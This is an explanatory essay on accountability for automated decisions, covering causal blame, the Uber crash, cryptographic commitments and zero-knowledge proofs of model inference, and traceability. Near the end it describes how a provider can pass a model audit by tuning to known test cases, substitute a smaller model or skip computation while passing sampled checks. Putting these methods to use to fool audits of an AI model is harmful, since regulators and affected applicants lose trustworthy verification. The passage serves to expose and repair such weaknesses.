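Even a well-designed protocol cannot always reveal everyone who caused a violation. Suppose Ana leaks a file only after Ben sends her a private message saying "go". If Ben had behaved properly, Ana would have done nothing, so they caused the leak jointly. But a judge who cannot see private messages has the same evidence as if Ana had acted alone. Ana could also falsely claim that Ben provoked her. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021), in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, conclude that full accountability is impossible for any protocol of interest if its participants can communicate privately.

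They suggest that the judge should consider only the simplest explanations of the evidence, in which case Ana alone would be blamed. This guarantees that everyone the judge blames did deviate, but someone who privately encouraged them may escape blame. That trade-off is reasonable for a lender's access logs, since the person who opened the file is responsible for opening it even if someone else encouraged them. It is less satisfactory when a junior employee carries out improper instructions that a manager gave by telephone.

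### Punishment without a name

*Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) defines accountability by punishment instead of identification. Someone who violates a policy must be punished, either automatically or through an authority. *Accountability and Identifiability*, which presents the same model, allows the person punished to remain anonymous.

Suppose brokers submit loan applications under pseudonyms and each leaves a deposit of €1,000. If an application turns out to contain forged payslips, the software keeps the deposit. The broker is accountable in Feigenbaum's sense even though nobody learns who they are. If a judge correctly names a broker but nobody can punish them, the system provides only identification.

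Künnemann, Garg and Backes accept that punishment can preserve anonymity, but reply that it must still reach the right target. The software must identify whose deposit to keep, even if only by a pseudonym. They therefore study whether the verdict is correct and leave the effect of the penalty to others. A forfeited deposit might deter the next forger, but the refused applicant could not use it to sue anyone.

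### Two careless drivers

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" someone's conduct. Kacianka and Pretschner give a case in which this test fails. Alice is texting at the wheel, Bob runs a red light, and their cars collide. If Alice had not been texting, Bob would still have run the light and caused the crash, so her texting does not count as a cause. If her texting would also have caused a crash without Bob's mistake, his mistake does not count either, and by this test the crash has no cause.

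A structural causal model makes the problem precise. It consists of background variables whose values are taken as given, variables the model explains, and a function that gives each explained variable's value from the other variables. Let *A* = 1 if Alice is texting, *B* = 1 if Bob runs the light and *C* = 1 if they crash. If either mistake is enough to cause a crash, *C* = max(*A*, *B*). In fact, *A* and *B* are both 1, so *C* is 1. Changing *A* to 0 leaves *C* at 1.

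Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual cause allows the investigator to change other facts before testing whether something was a cause. If *B* is set to 0, so that Bob stops at the light, whether there is a crash depends on whether Alice is texting, so her texting was a cause. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Further conditions limit which facts the investigator may change, since otherwise almost anything could become a cause. Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that the investigator may only hold other facts fixed at their actual values. Under this version, the two mistakes together are the cause, and each is a part of it.

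The applicant could face the same problem. Suppose the credit bureau still lists a debt she repaid in January, and the vendor's March update contains a fault. Together, these mistakes give her a score of 0.58, below the passing threshold of 0.62. Correcting only the debt would raise her score to 0.60, and reversing only the update would raise it to 0.61, so she would still fail. With neither mistake, she would score 0.66 and pass. The bureau and the vendor can each truthfully say that she would have failed without its mistake, but under Halpern and Pearl's definition that does not excuse either of them.

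### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern extended this idea in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) to measure how responsible each cause is. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference. Five other votes would have to change, making the result 6–5, before a given winning voter's choice became decisive. So *k* = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so *k* = 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. Alice and Bob each have a degree of 1/2, and so do the wrong debt and the faulty update.

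These numbers are not shares of a total. The 6–5 vote makes six people each fully responsible, so a court could not use the figures to divide compensation. If the lender replaced a panel of 11 officers with one of 21, each member's responsibility for a unanimous refusal would fall from 1/6 to 1/11, although every member had done the same thing. A lender could bring each member's responsibility for a unanimous refusal close to zero by making the panel large enough.

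Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what people knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Before the shots, each had a one in ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

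### Definitions as diagrams

The faulty update caused the refusal, but only a person or an organisation can answer for it. Kacianka and Pretschner use causal models to connect causes to those who are accountable. They draw a definition of accountability as a pattern of arrows and the system as a larger diagram of causes, then look for the pattern in the diagram. The designer chooses the event that someone should answer for, identifies the people and organisations who could answer, picks a definition and checks whether its pattern is present. If it is missing, the designer changes the system.

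In the pattern for Lindberg's definition, an arrow runs from the agent's action to its effect. It may pass through something in between, such as the power steering between a driver and the wheels. Further arrows run to the principal, who learns what happened but does not influence it. The pattern for RACI, a management scheme, is larger because it also includes a person who gives the agent the task and people the agent consults beforehand. A system cannot be accountable in a given sense without the pattern that sense requires. Even when the pattern is present, people must still set up the right to ask questions and the power to penalise.

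The method can also reduce record-keeping. If the diagram proves that a variable has no influence on the outcome, the designer can justify not storing it, which is useful for sensitive data such as religion. But Bovens's and Lindberg's definitions produce the same diagram even though they differ on whether the actor must face possible consequences for a bad decision, so an engineer cannot tell from the diagram whether that requirement applies.

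### Three designs for the Uber car

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dimly lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had repeatedly misclassified her, and the safety driver was distracted and did not brake in time. The police first blamed Herzberg for crossing illegally, and attention then turned to the driver. Volvo, which had built the car, said that its own collision avoidance system would have prevented the crash but that Uber had switched it off. The laser sensor's manufacturer said the sensor could detect pedestrians but did not decide when to brake.

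Kacianka and Pretschner compare three possible designs for such a car. In one, the driver can take over at any time. In another, the driver's commands pass through the software, which can override them. In the last, the driver has no control at all. Each variable in their model is either true or false. The car changes course, *T*, if the software (*S*), Volvo's emergency brake (*E*) or, in the design with a takeover, the driver (*D*) makes it do so:

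*T* = *S* or *E* or *D*

If *T* is false, the car hits the pedestrian. Suppose nobody acts. In the design with a takeover, changing *D* to true prevents the crash, so the driver's failure to act is a cause. In the design without driver control, *D* is not in the equation, so the driver is not a cause and cannot be accountable. Because Uber can also disable Volvo's brake, Uber is the only party left. Kacianka and Pretschner find this design the clearest, but they note that a company might prefer to keep a human involved, since the system could then make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable for them.

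Their model uses one variable for Uber, which is true both when Uber's software steers the car away and when Uber disables Volvo's brake. This means that whenever Uber disables the brake in the model, its software saves the pedestrian. The model therefore cannot represent the real case, in which Uber disabled the brake and its software failed. With two separate variables, and if Volvo was right about its brake, there are three causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1: Uber's decision to disable the brake, the software's failure and the driver's inattention. Volvo is not a cause, because nothing it did with a disabled brake would have changed the outcome.

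Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but in 2020 they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board had named her distraction as the probable cause, but it had also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

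### When everyone followed the rules

A judge can find a violation only if someone has written down a goal for the system. Learned systems often lack an obvious goal, unlike elections. The credit model only had to match past loans, which doesn't define a wrongful refusal, so the vendor can dismiss a mistaken refusal as an expected error.

The lender can still set goals for the process around the model. It might promise that every score comes from the model version it reports, or that it deletes repaid debts within 30 days. It could also allow some errors, as Küsters and Müller do for lost votes, by promising that no more than 1% of refusals will be based on a debt the applicant has repaid. A judge could then hold the lender to that limit, but this would not help an applicant who fell within the permitted 1%.

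The case is harder when everyone follows instructions and the result is still unacceptable. In the Dutch benefits affair, caseworkers followed the office's procedure when they reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores, and the citizenship indicator was part of the model they were given. If the goal is that nobody selects families by nationality, the procedure itself violates it. Under the definition of Künnemann, Garg and Backes, the verdict contains only the empty group, because the violation did not require anyone to deviate. A protocol designer would conclude from this verdict that the protocol was badly written, while to a parent it would look as if everyone had been acquitted.

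The best reply is to treat the people who write the procedure as participants who have their own rules to follow. If discrimination law is part of the protocol, the officials who added the indicator deviated from it and the caseworkers did not. This verdict is sensible, but it requires a rule from outside the organisation, because if the office had written all the rules, it could only have been guilty of carelessness.

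### Disputes over the causal model

Kacianka and Pretschner acknowledge that causes are always relative to a model. After the Uber crash, critics also blamed Arizona's road layout, which favoured cars over pedestrians, and the decision to put only one person in the car. The city can count as a cause only if the model includes the road. Each party to a dispute will prefer a model that traces the violation to someone else.

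Missing evidence makes it even harder to find who caused a violation. In *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) imagine a cleaning robot alone in a room with a vase, which someone later finds broken. The robot's log shows a collision 15 seconds after the previous one. Collisions with walls usually come about 30 seconds apart, or 5 seconds apart when the robot is turning, so it probably hit something else. It might have hit the vase, or a cat that got scared and jumped into the vase. The log can't show which, because nobody designed the robot to record cats. Kacianka and his colleagues accept that "We do not know" may sometimes be the best available answer.

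Defenders of causal models can reply that people who don't draw a diagram make the same assumptions less openly. An auditor can also work out the verdict under each party's model and see who is identified as a cause in all of them. The model of a software decision is partly beyond dispute because the decision, unlike a car crash, can be rerun. If the vendor has kept both sets of parameters, anyone with access can correct the applicant's debt, run the March version again and get 0.60. The parties may still disagree about earlier causes, such as whether the vendor would have built a better model from different loans.

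### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly in control of a plane that normally flew itself, put it into a stall. Many accounts blamed the crash on pilot error.

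Chockler and Halpern's measure gives no extra weight to the last person who could have prevented the harm, who is usually the operator, so a causal analysis that uses it need not encourage blaming the operator. In the corrected model of the Uber crash, the decision to disable the brake has the same degree of responsibility as the driver's distraction, even though it came much earlier. An investigator who calculated these degrees would have had to explain why only the driver faced charges.

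Verdicts based on misconduct protect the operator less reliably, because they depend on which rules applied to whom. They can never name a credit officer who checks each file exactly as instructed. But if the lender tells officers to verify every debt and allows them forty seconds per file, almost all of them will have broken a rule. The Uber driver was supposed to watch the road and did not. If no rule prohibited Uber from disabling the brake or required its software to recognise a pedestrian in the road, the verdict is {{driver}}. If a rule also required test cars to keep an independent emergency brake switched on, Uber would have broken it too. The brake would have stopped the car despite the driver's distraction, and an attentive driver could have stopped it without the brake. Neither violation was sufficient alone to cause the collision, so the verdict becomes {{driver, Uber}}.

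## Accountability as proof that the announced rule was applied

An investigator looking for a culprit after something has gone wrong depends on evidence that a careless or dishonest lender may not have kept. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) propose that organisations create the evidence while they make decisions. They focus on whether the lender applied the rule it had announced, and they want the lender to be able to prove this even if the rule stays secret.

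### Procedural regularity

Their name for this property is procedural regularity. A decision process has it if it meets four conditions:

1. The organisation uses the same rule for every decision.
2. It fully specifies the rule, and reliably records it, before it knows whom the rule will affect.
3. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
4. If the rule needs random values, no interested party can control them.

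The idea comes from American due process, which requires rules to be general and not made for one person. Fixing the rule in advance matters because a general rule can still be written to target one person. For example, a tax authority that can guess what someone's return will contain might give extra weight to her postcode, sex and month of birth, a combination that almost nobody else shares.

In the loan case, the rule consists of the parameters θ, the threshold of 0.62 and the program that combines them with an applicant's facts. If the refused applicant had applied in February, before the update of 1 March, the lender would have adopted the new rule after receiving her file. That would break the requirement to fix the rule in advance, even if nobody intended to harm her.

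### Why publishing the program does not settle it

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing a system's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for checking that it applied the announced rule.

Publishing the code is not sufficient because an applicant can read the whole program and still not know whether the lender ran it on her file. She learns even less from the code of a learned model, because it contains the training method, while the rule is in the parameters. Even experts who have both the code and the parameters may be unable to predict what the program will do. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. Some systems also change their parameters after every decision, so a published rule is out of date after the next one.

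A lender can prove things about a rule while keeping it secret, so it does not need to publish the rule. Kroll and colleagues think secrecy is often legitimate because tax cheats who knew the rule could avoid the signs auditors look for, a lender may have trade secrets, and the inputs include applicants' private finances. They also worry that borrowers who know the formula will manipulate their scores. This worry is less convincing for loans than for tax audits, because an applicant who pays off a credit card to raise her score really does have less debt.

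### Sealing the rule

The proposal combines two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. To make a commitment, the lender feeds a file and a random key into a public function and publishes the resulting short string. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the lender cannot find a different file and key that give the same string. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a saleswoman could prove that she had paid enough tax without revealing her prices.

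For the refused loan, the steps are as follows:

1. On 1 March, the lender seals the program, the parameters and the threshold in commitment *A*. It publishes *A* somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. On 3 March, it seals the applicant's facts in commitment *B*.
3. It runs the model, gets 0.58, refuses her and seals the refusal in commitment *C*.
4. It gives her a zero-knowledge proof that the three commitments belong together.
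5. She checks the proof with public software. If other applicants' proofs refer to the same *A*, the lender used the same rule for them.
6. If she sues, a court can order the lender to hand over the files and keys. The court checks them against the published strings and repeats the calculation.

With *y* for the decision, the lender proves in step 4 that it knows values θ, *t*, *x* and *y* such that

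*A* seals (*f*, θ, *t*), *B* seals *x*, *C* seals *y*, and *y* = "approve" exactly when *f*(*x*, θ) ≥ *t*.

If an employee had secretly scored her with the February parameters and got a different decision, the lender could not produce a valid proof for the March commitment.

Commitments alone would protect the loan applicant less than commitments combined with a zero-knowledge proof. The lender could seal a meaningless file, or destroy the key and say it was lost. The court would know that something was wrong but not what, though it could assume the worst about the missing file. A zero-knowledge proof rules out the meaningless file because the lender has to show that the sealed rule produces the decision, but the lender can still lose the key afterwards.

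The lender must design its system for this from the start. If the program reads from a changing database while it runs, nobody can repeat the decision later unless the lender records each value it read as an input. The proofs also cover only the decisions for which the lender produces them, so if a branch manager turns someone away by telephone, there may be no commitment to open. The same kind of seal helps to protect hash-chained logs, where later changes to an entry can be detected.

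All these guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for a cheating lender to solve. For example, the proofs in *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) depend on the difficulty of a problem about elliptic curves and on a secret number that nobody must know. A group of people generate this number together, and it stays secret if at least one of them is honest. Other proofs use hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and these proofs may also withstand quantum computers.

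AI systems helped researchers find weaknesses in several cryptographic schemes in 2026. A weakness in one scheme does not by itself let a lender forge proofs that depend on a different problem, but it is a reason not to treat a cryptographic seal as permanent. If someone solved the underlying problem in ten years, the lender might be able to make an old seal appear to contain a rule it had never used. A dated copy of the rule file, held by an independent custodian, would protect the applicant against that.

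### Lotteries

Suppose the lender picks one refusal in twenty at random for a credit officer to review. An applicant whose refusal is not picked cannot tell bad luck from favouritism, since a fair draw could have produced any selection. A manager could also repeat the draw until it left out the files he disliked.

Kroll and colleagues examine a real lottery with this weakness, the US State Department's annual draw for 50,000 permanent resident visas. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw and get the same result. Some applicants suspected that the government favoured its friends, which put winners at risk of reprisals from people who saw a visa as a reward for collaboration. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results.

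The solution is a seed, a single recorded random number from which the software calculates all the others. Anyone with the seed can repeat the draw exactly. The department must not be able to choose the seed by itself, so it could combine a number it committed to earlier, one from a public ceremony and the numbers that applicants write on their forms. It may also have to commit to the order of the applications, because changing the order would change who wins.

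The department could still enter fictitious applicants and give their winning places to people it favoured. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove there are no extra entries, and suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting. The opposite problem, a missing entry, would arise if the lender left an applicant's refusal out of the draw.

### When the rule is a neural network

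If the vendor replaced the credit model with a neural network, the lender could follow the same steps, with the network's parameters in the envelope. A court that opened the envelope could still confirm that the lender had used those parameters, but producing the proof would take far more work.

Most of what a neural network does is multiply numbers by weights and add up the results. Suppose four facts have the values 2, 4, 5 and 1, and their weights are 3, 1, 2 and 4. The total is 6 + 4 + 10 + 4 = 24. The lender wants to convince a checker of this total without making the checker redo the sum. In a method called sumcheck, it sends the formula

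*q*(*z*) = 10 + 16*z* − 12*z*²

Here *q*(0) = 10 is the subtotal for the first two facts and *q*(1) = 14 is the subtotal for the other two. The checker confirms that they add up to 24, then picks a random *z* and asks the lender to prove that *q*(*z*) is correct, which involves a sum half as long. If the lender had falsely claimed a total of 25, it would have had to send a different formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of *z*, and the checker chooses from an enormous number of values, so the lender would almost certainly have to defend another false claim about the shorter sum. The halving continues until a single value remains, which the checker compares with the commitment.

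Checking a sum of a million terms takes only about 20 rounds. Zero-knowledge versions add random numbers to hide the real values. Some steps in a network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are not sums. For those, the lender proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

These methods need exact whole numbers, but neural networks normally use rounded decimals, and the last digits of a sum can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces a language model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always gives the same result for the same input. On a standard collection of text, the two models ranked the same next token (a word or part of a word) highest in 86.3% of positions.

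In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that such proofs concern a stand-in rather than the model the provider actually runs. The lender can meet this objection by making its decisions with the whole-number version. If it decided with the ordinary network and used the stand-in only for proofs, an applicant with a score near the 0.62 threshold could be above it in one and below it in the other.

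Song's alternative keeps the ordinary model and proves that a random sample of its calculations was correct to within rounding error. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens in an answer, and still pass. The check is strict enough to catch a company that secretly uses a much smaller model. But if a language model writes the lender's decision letter, the check could miss a one-word change that turns an approval into a refusal.

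### Scoring, training and audited properties

A lender could prove several things about its model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes proofs of inference, proofs of training and proofs of audited properties.

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. It would show the applicant that the sealed March model gave her 0.58. A proof of training shows that the vendor obtained the March parameters by running a stated procedure on a stated set of records. It would reveal whether the vendor had secretly left out 2,000 of the 10,000 loans, but not whether the original records were wrong.

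A proof of an audited property shows that the model passed some test, such as making few mistakes on a regulator's sample of loans. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a finished language model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. The auditor doesn't have to check the training, so the computation required does not grow with the number of training steps, but the auditor also learns nothing about how the developer trained the model.

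None of these proofs can replace another. The lender could prove that it used the March model correctly even if the vendor had trained it on stolen data, and a carefully trained model might still fail an accuracy test.

### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof is usually quick, but making one can take hundreds of times as long as the computation itself. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured this for GPT-2, a small language model, using the proof system from *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues). On a machine with 192 processor cores, the model took 94.55 milliseconds to produce its response for 64 tokens, and making the proof took 147.7 seconds. Dividing the proof into 12 parts that ran in parallel reduced this to 30.6 seconds. Checking the proof took about 0.3 seconds.

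By November 2026, researchers had proofs for much larger models. The figures below come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so they indicate only the general scale.

| What the proof covers | Model | Proving time or speed | Compared with ordinary computation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference on 64 tokens, as one proof | GPT-2 | 147.7 seconds | about 1,560 times as long | Sanjaya and colleagues |
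| The same inference, in 12 parts | GPT-2 | 30.6 seconds | about 320 times as long | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| Inference on 4,096 tokens, without zero knowledge | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times as long | Solberg |
| Inference on 1,024-token passages, with zero knowledge (FlashProve) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | about 111 tokens per second | 71 to 93 times as long | Solberg; Song |
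| One step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | about 1,000 times as long | Xia and colleagues |

Solberg's proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which is cheap enough for many important decisions. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 proofs would expose its parameters. The method therefore suits models whose parameters are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the parameters. According to Solberg, FlashProve's standard proof checks only the one token that follows the passage, so a company would need more than that to cover a whole letter.

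Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found that the most computationally demanding part varied with the system and the length of the text, so removing a single bottleneck would not make all such proofs efficient. They also found that a proof can run out of memory even when its running time would be practical. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion parameters took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor had, but an 80-gigabyte processor finished the proof in 327 seconds. Longer inputs also increase proving time. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens made proofs for two versions of GPT-2 take about 1.8 times as long.

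General-purpose proof systems can also be slow. Chen and colleagues note that one could take hundreds of hours to prove a single inference by a model with 7 billion parameters, while faster systems often work for only one type of model. ZKTorch assembles its proofs from standard parts that cover 61 common operations. Its proofs are at least 3 times smaller than those of specialised systems, and it produces them up to 6 times faster than a general-purpose system.

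A company can save far more computing time by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that reveals only the values along one path through the network. Committing to all the network's intermediate values takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full cryptographic proof of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The guarantee depends partly on an assumption about how neural networks behave.

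The lender's model has 50,000 parameters, while the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million, so a proof for one loan should take far less computation than any in the table. The computation required would be a better excuse for not providing proofs if the lender used a large language model to read every applicant's bank statements.

### Certified models that fail in practice

A company can prove that its model passed a test and still deploy a model that does badly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that saves money by denying claims but has to prove to an auditor that its model is accurate. If the auditor uses a public set of test cases, or sends the cases before the insurer has sealed its model, the insurer can prepare a model that answers those cases correctly and denies almost all other claims. The proof would still be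 valid because the model did pass the test. In one of the paper's experiments, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit cases but less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population.

They also made unfair models look fair. The models gave both sexes favourable decisions at almost the same rate on the audit cases, but in use the gap between the sexes was close to the largest possible. Standard statistical tests often failed to detect anything unusual about the training data. Privacy certificates rely on limits to how much one person's data can affect the model, but a company can get around those limits by including the same person's record many times.

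Six of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in these schemes still works, but it is a mistake to treat a proof about one set of cases as a guarantee about future ones.

Their repair requires the company to seal its model before the auditor draws new cases at random. The company then proves how the model performs on those cases, and later proves that each decision came from the sealed model, so it cannot switch models after the audit. This makes the company fix its rule before it knows the test cases, whereas Kroll and colleagues wanted the lender to do so before it knew the applicants.

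The auditor can calculate how many cases it needs. Let *t* be the highest acceptable error rate, δ a margin and *n* the number of cases. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on the sample is at most *t* + δ. The probability of failing a model whose true error rate is within *t* is then at most

2*e*^(−2*n*δ²)

and the same limit applies to the probability of passing a model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this is less than 0.001. If the regulator accepts an error rate of 5%, the lender passes with up to 7% on the sample, and the regulator can be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9%. Halving the margin would require four times as many cases.

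The auditor needs new cases for each audit, because a company that has seen the old ones can prepare for them. The cases must also resemble those the model will be used on. This is especially hard in lending, because even a random sample of past loans includes only people whom some lender considered a good risk.

The repair does not solve the problem with privacy certificates either, because the company chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could digitally sign their own records, which would let an auditor detect copies, but leave the design to later research.

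### An unjust rule

Suppose the lender deducts 0.05 from the score of everyone born abroad. An applicant born abroad who scores 0.58 would have scored 0.63 without the deduction and got the loan. The process still has procedural regularity if the lender seals the rule on 1 March, applies it to every applicant and publishes valid proofs.

Kroll and colleagues regard procedural regularity as a baseline and say that showing a rule to be justified is a separate task. They argue that regularity makes this task possible, since a court can only judge a lender's rule if it knows which rule the lender used. In the Dutch benefits affair, the regulator could not verify which indicators the tax administration had used before March 2016. If the administration had published a dated commitment to each scorecard, the regulator could have demanded the files and checked that they were genuine. Using citizenship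 as an indicator would have been just as discriminatory, but its use would have been much easier to prove.

The lender can also prove some facts about the rule itself. For example, it can run the sealed program twice and prove that changing an applicant's recorded sex would not change her score. That does not rule out discrimination, because the model might use an occupation that few men have as a proxy for sex.

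The reply is convincing where a court or regulator can order the lender to reveal the sealed rule. Where nobody has that power, secrecy is a serious disadvantage. An applicant could argue against a published deduction for people born abroad, but she may never find out about a sealed one.

### A fair rule with false inputs

Suppose the rule is fair, but the credit bureau still lists a debt that the applicant repaid in January. The lender seals the wrong figure in *B*, the model gives her 0.58, and the proof is still valid. Zero-knowledge proofs show that the lender calculated correctly from the facts it entered, but not that those facts are true. A dishonest lender could even decide to refuse her first, then enter debts that would produce a refusal.

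The commitment does give her some protection. If the lender has to give her the key to *B*, she can open the envelope containing her facts and find the debt. The lender cannot then claim that it used the correct figure. The credit bureau could also digitally sign each figure it supplies, and the lender could include a check of the signature in its proof. This would stop the lender from inventing debts, but the bureau's own mistakes would still carry a valid signature.

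Once the bureau corrects the figure, the lender can run the sealed rule again and prove that it produced the new result. If the correction raises her score only to 0.60, the lender can prove that it would have refused her anyway, without revealing the rule's parameters.

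## What it means to trace a decision to its origins

A cryptographic proof can show that the lender applied its sealed rule to the debt in the applicant's file, but not how the debt got there or why the vendor replaced the model two days earlier. To find that out, someone has to follow records back from the refusal. Standards bodies and researchers call this traceability, but they disagree about what it covers, so a lender could satisfy one definition and fail another.

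### Three definitions

ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for developing and maintaining software, defines traceability as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between separate items. The items may be requirements, parts of a system, tests or tasks, especially where one came from another. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes this definition and a related technical report, which defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product establishes its "reason for existing".

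To trace the refused loan, the lender would need links from the score of 0.58 to the March parameters, from the parameters to the vendor's tests of them, and from the tests to the requirement they checked. Traceability is a matter of degree here, so a lender with half of these links has partial traceability. All of the links could exist without any record of a person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) focuses on the person involved. Its security control SA-8(22), which myctrl.tools' *SA-8(22) Accountability And Traceability* reproduces, concerns tracing an action that affects security to the entity on whose behalf someone takes it. The system has to identify that entity uniquely, record the sequence of actions, and protect the record from unauthorised access and changes. The vendor would have to know which engineer installed the March parameters and for whom. If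 five engineers shared a password, the vendor could not meet this requirement. But a log can identify the right engineer without recording why she acted.

Kroll sets a higher standard in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). The records must show how a system worked, and how and why people created it, in a way that explains its behavior. The lender would have to show why it wanted a credit model and why the manager chose 0.62, and the vendor would have to show what the March update was for.

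Suppose the vendor's entry for the update reads "Change 212, installed by engineer 7 for the credit team, implements requirement 14", and requirement 14 reads "Improve the model". The entry largely satisfies the ISO and NIST definitions because it connects the update to a requirement and a person. But the applicant still could not tell whether "improve" meant identifying more people who default or rejecting more people with old debts, which is a failure only under Kroll's definition.

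### Following data between organisations

Much of the evidence about the refusal is outside the lender. The applicant's bank reported her debt to the credit bureau, the bureau passed it to the lender, and the lender's software fed it to the vendor's model. Singh, Cobbe and Norval observe in *Decision Provenance* (2018) that people usually lose sight of data once it moves from one piece of software or organisation to another. They propose recording the whole chain, which they call decision provenance. The record covers a decision's inputs, its nature and its later effects, and it includes the decisions people made while designing the system.

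Tracing a decision includes following its later effects, while the provenance of a single figure covers only its origins. If the lender reports its refusal to the bureau, another lender's model may count it against the applicant next week. When the bureau deletes the repaid debt, someone with records of where that figure was sent can find every decision that relied on it. The Dutch tax administration would have needed such records to repair the damage from its list of suspected people, because taking an innocent family off the list would not have changed the risk models already trained on the list.

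Organisations also have a legal reason to keep these records. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. A lender that buys data cannot check this unless it knows where the data came from and on what conditions. Singh and his colleagues therefore want each organisation to record when it shared data, with whom, on what legal basis and with what restrictions. They present decision provenance as a concept that needs more research. It also depends heavily on cooperation, because the lender cannot tell from its own records which bank reported the debt if the bureau never recorded it.

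### Records at every stage

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) bases reviewability, the practice of keeping records at every stage, on English administrative law. A court that reviews a public body's decision generally asks whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. For example, it asks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Officials have no general duty to give reasons.

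A reviewer could examine the credit model in the same way without understanding its parameters. She would look at which facts about borrowers the vendor chose to use, which loans it trained the model on and what the lender entered for this applicant. Cobbe and her colleagues would examine the whole process, as reviewers of public bodies do, but they don't want to hold private lenders to the same legal standards. They divide the process into four stages.

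| Stage | Steps | Useful records for the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why the lender wanted a model, its contract with the vendor, its assessment of the risk of discrimination |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the 10,000 loans came from, how the vendor handled missing incomes, which designs it rejected, test results for the March update |
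| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | How the lender trained its staff, what the system and the credit officer did on 3 March, what happened after the refusal |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the refusal and what they found, what the lender released and to whom |

The records have to show what people actually did, because staff often depart from the manual. A rule that officers must telephone applicants about disputed debts is not evidence that anyone telephoned a particular applicant. Gaps in the records can also mislead. If the vendor logs everything its software does but keeps no minutes of meetings, an investigator may blame the software for a choice that a manager made.

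Cobbe and colleagues propose that the information kept about a decision should be relevant to whoever is owed the account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate to the scrutiny needed, and comprehensible to the people who will read it. An ombudsman and an engineer would therefore need different files on the same refused application. Recording everything would take enormous amounts of storage, put applicants' privacy at risk and make the useful material hard to find.

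The framework leaves each organisation to decide which records pass these tests, which gives a lender some room to hide information. Cobbe and colleagues also accept that records are of little use unless somebody has the power to act on them. Suppliers can also make a decision hard to trace. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because another company owned the system and it was protected as intellectual property. A lender can avoid this problem only when it commissions a system, by insisting on a contract that lets it audit the vendor and demand information.

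### The objection that learned models are too opaque

Reviewability depends on a reviewer being able to learn enough without understanding the model. A critic may object that this skips the most important step. Records can link the refusal to the score and the parameters to the training data, but the model gets from the parameters to the score through thousands of calculations that nobody can put into words. If so, every trace through a learned model is missing that step, and the only safe policy is to keep such models out of important decisions.

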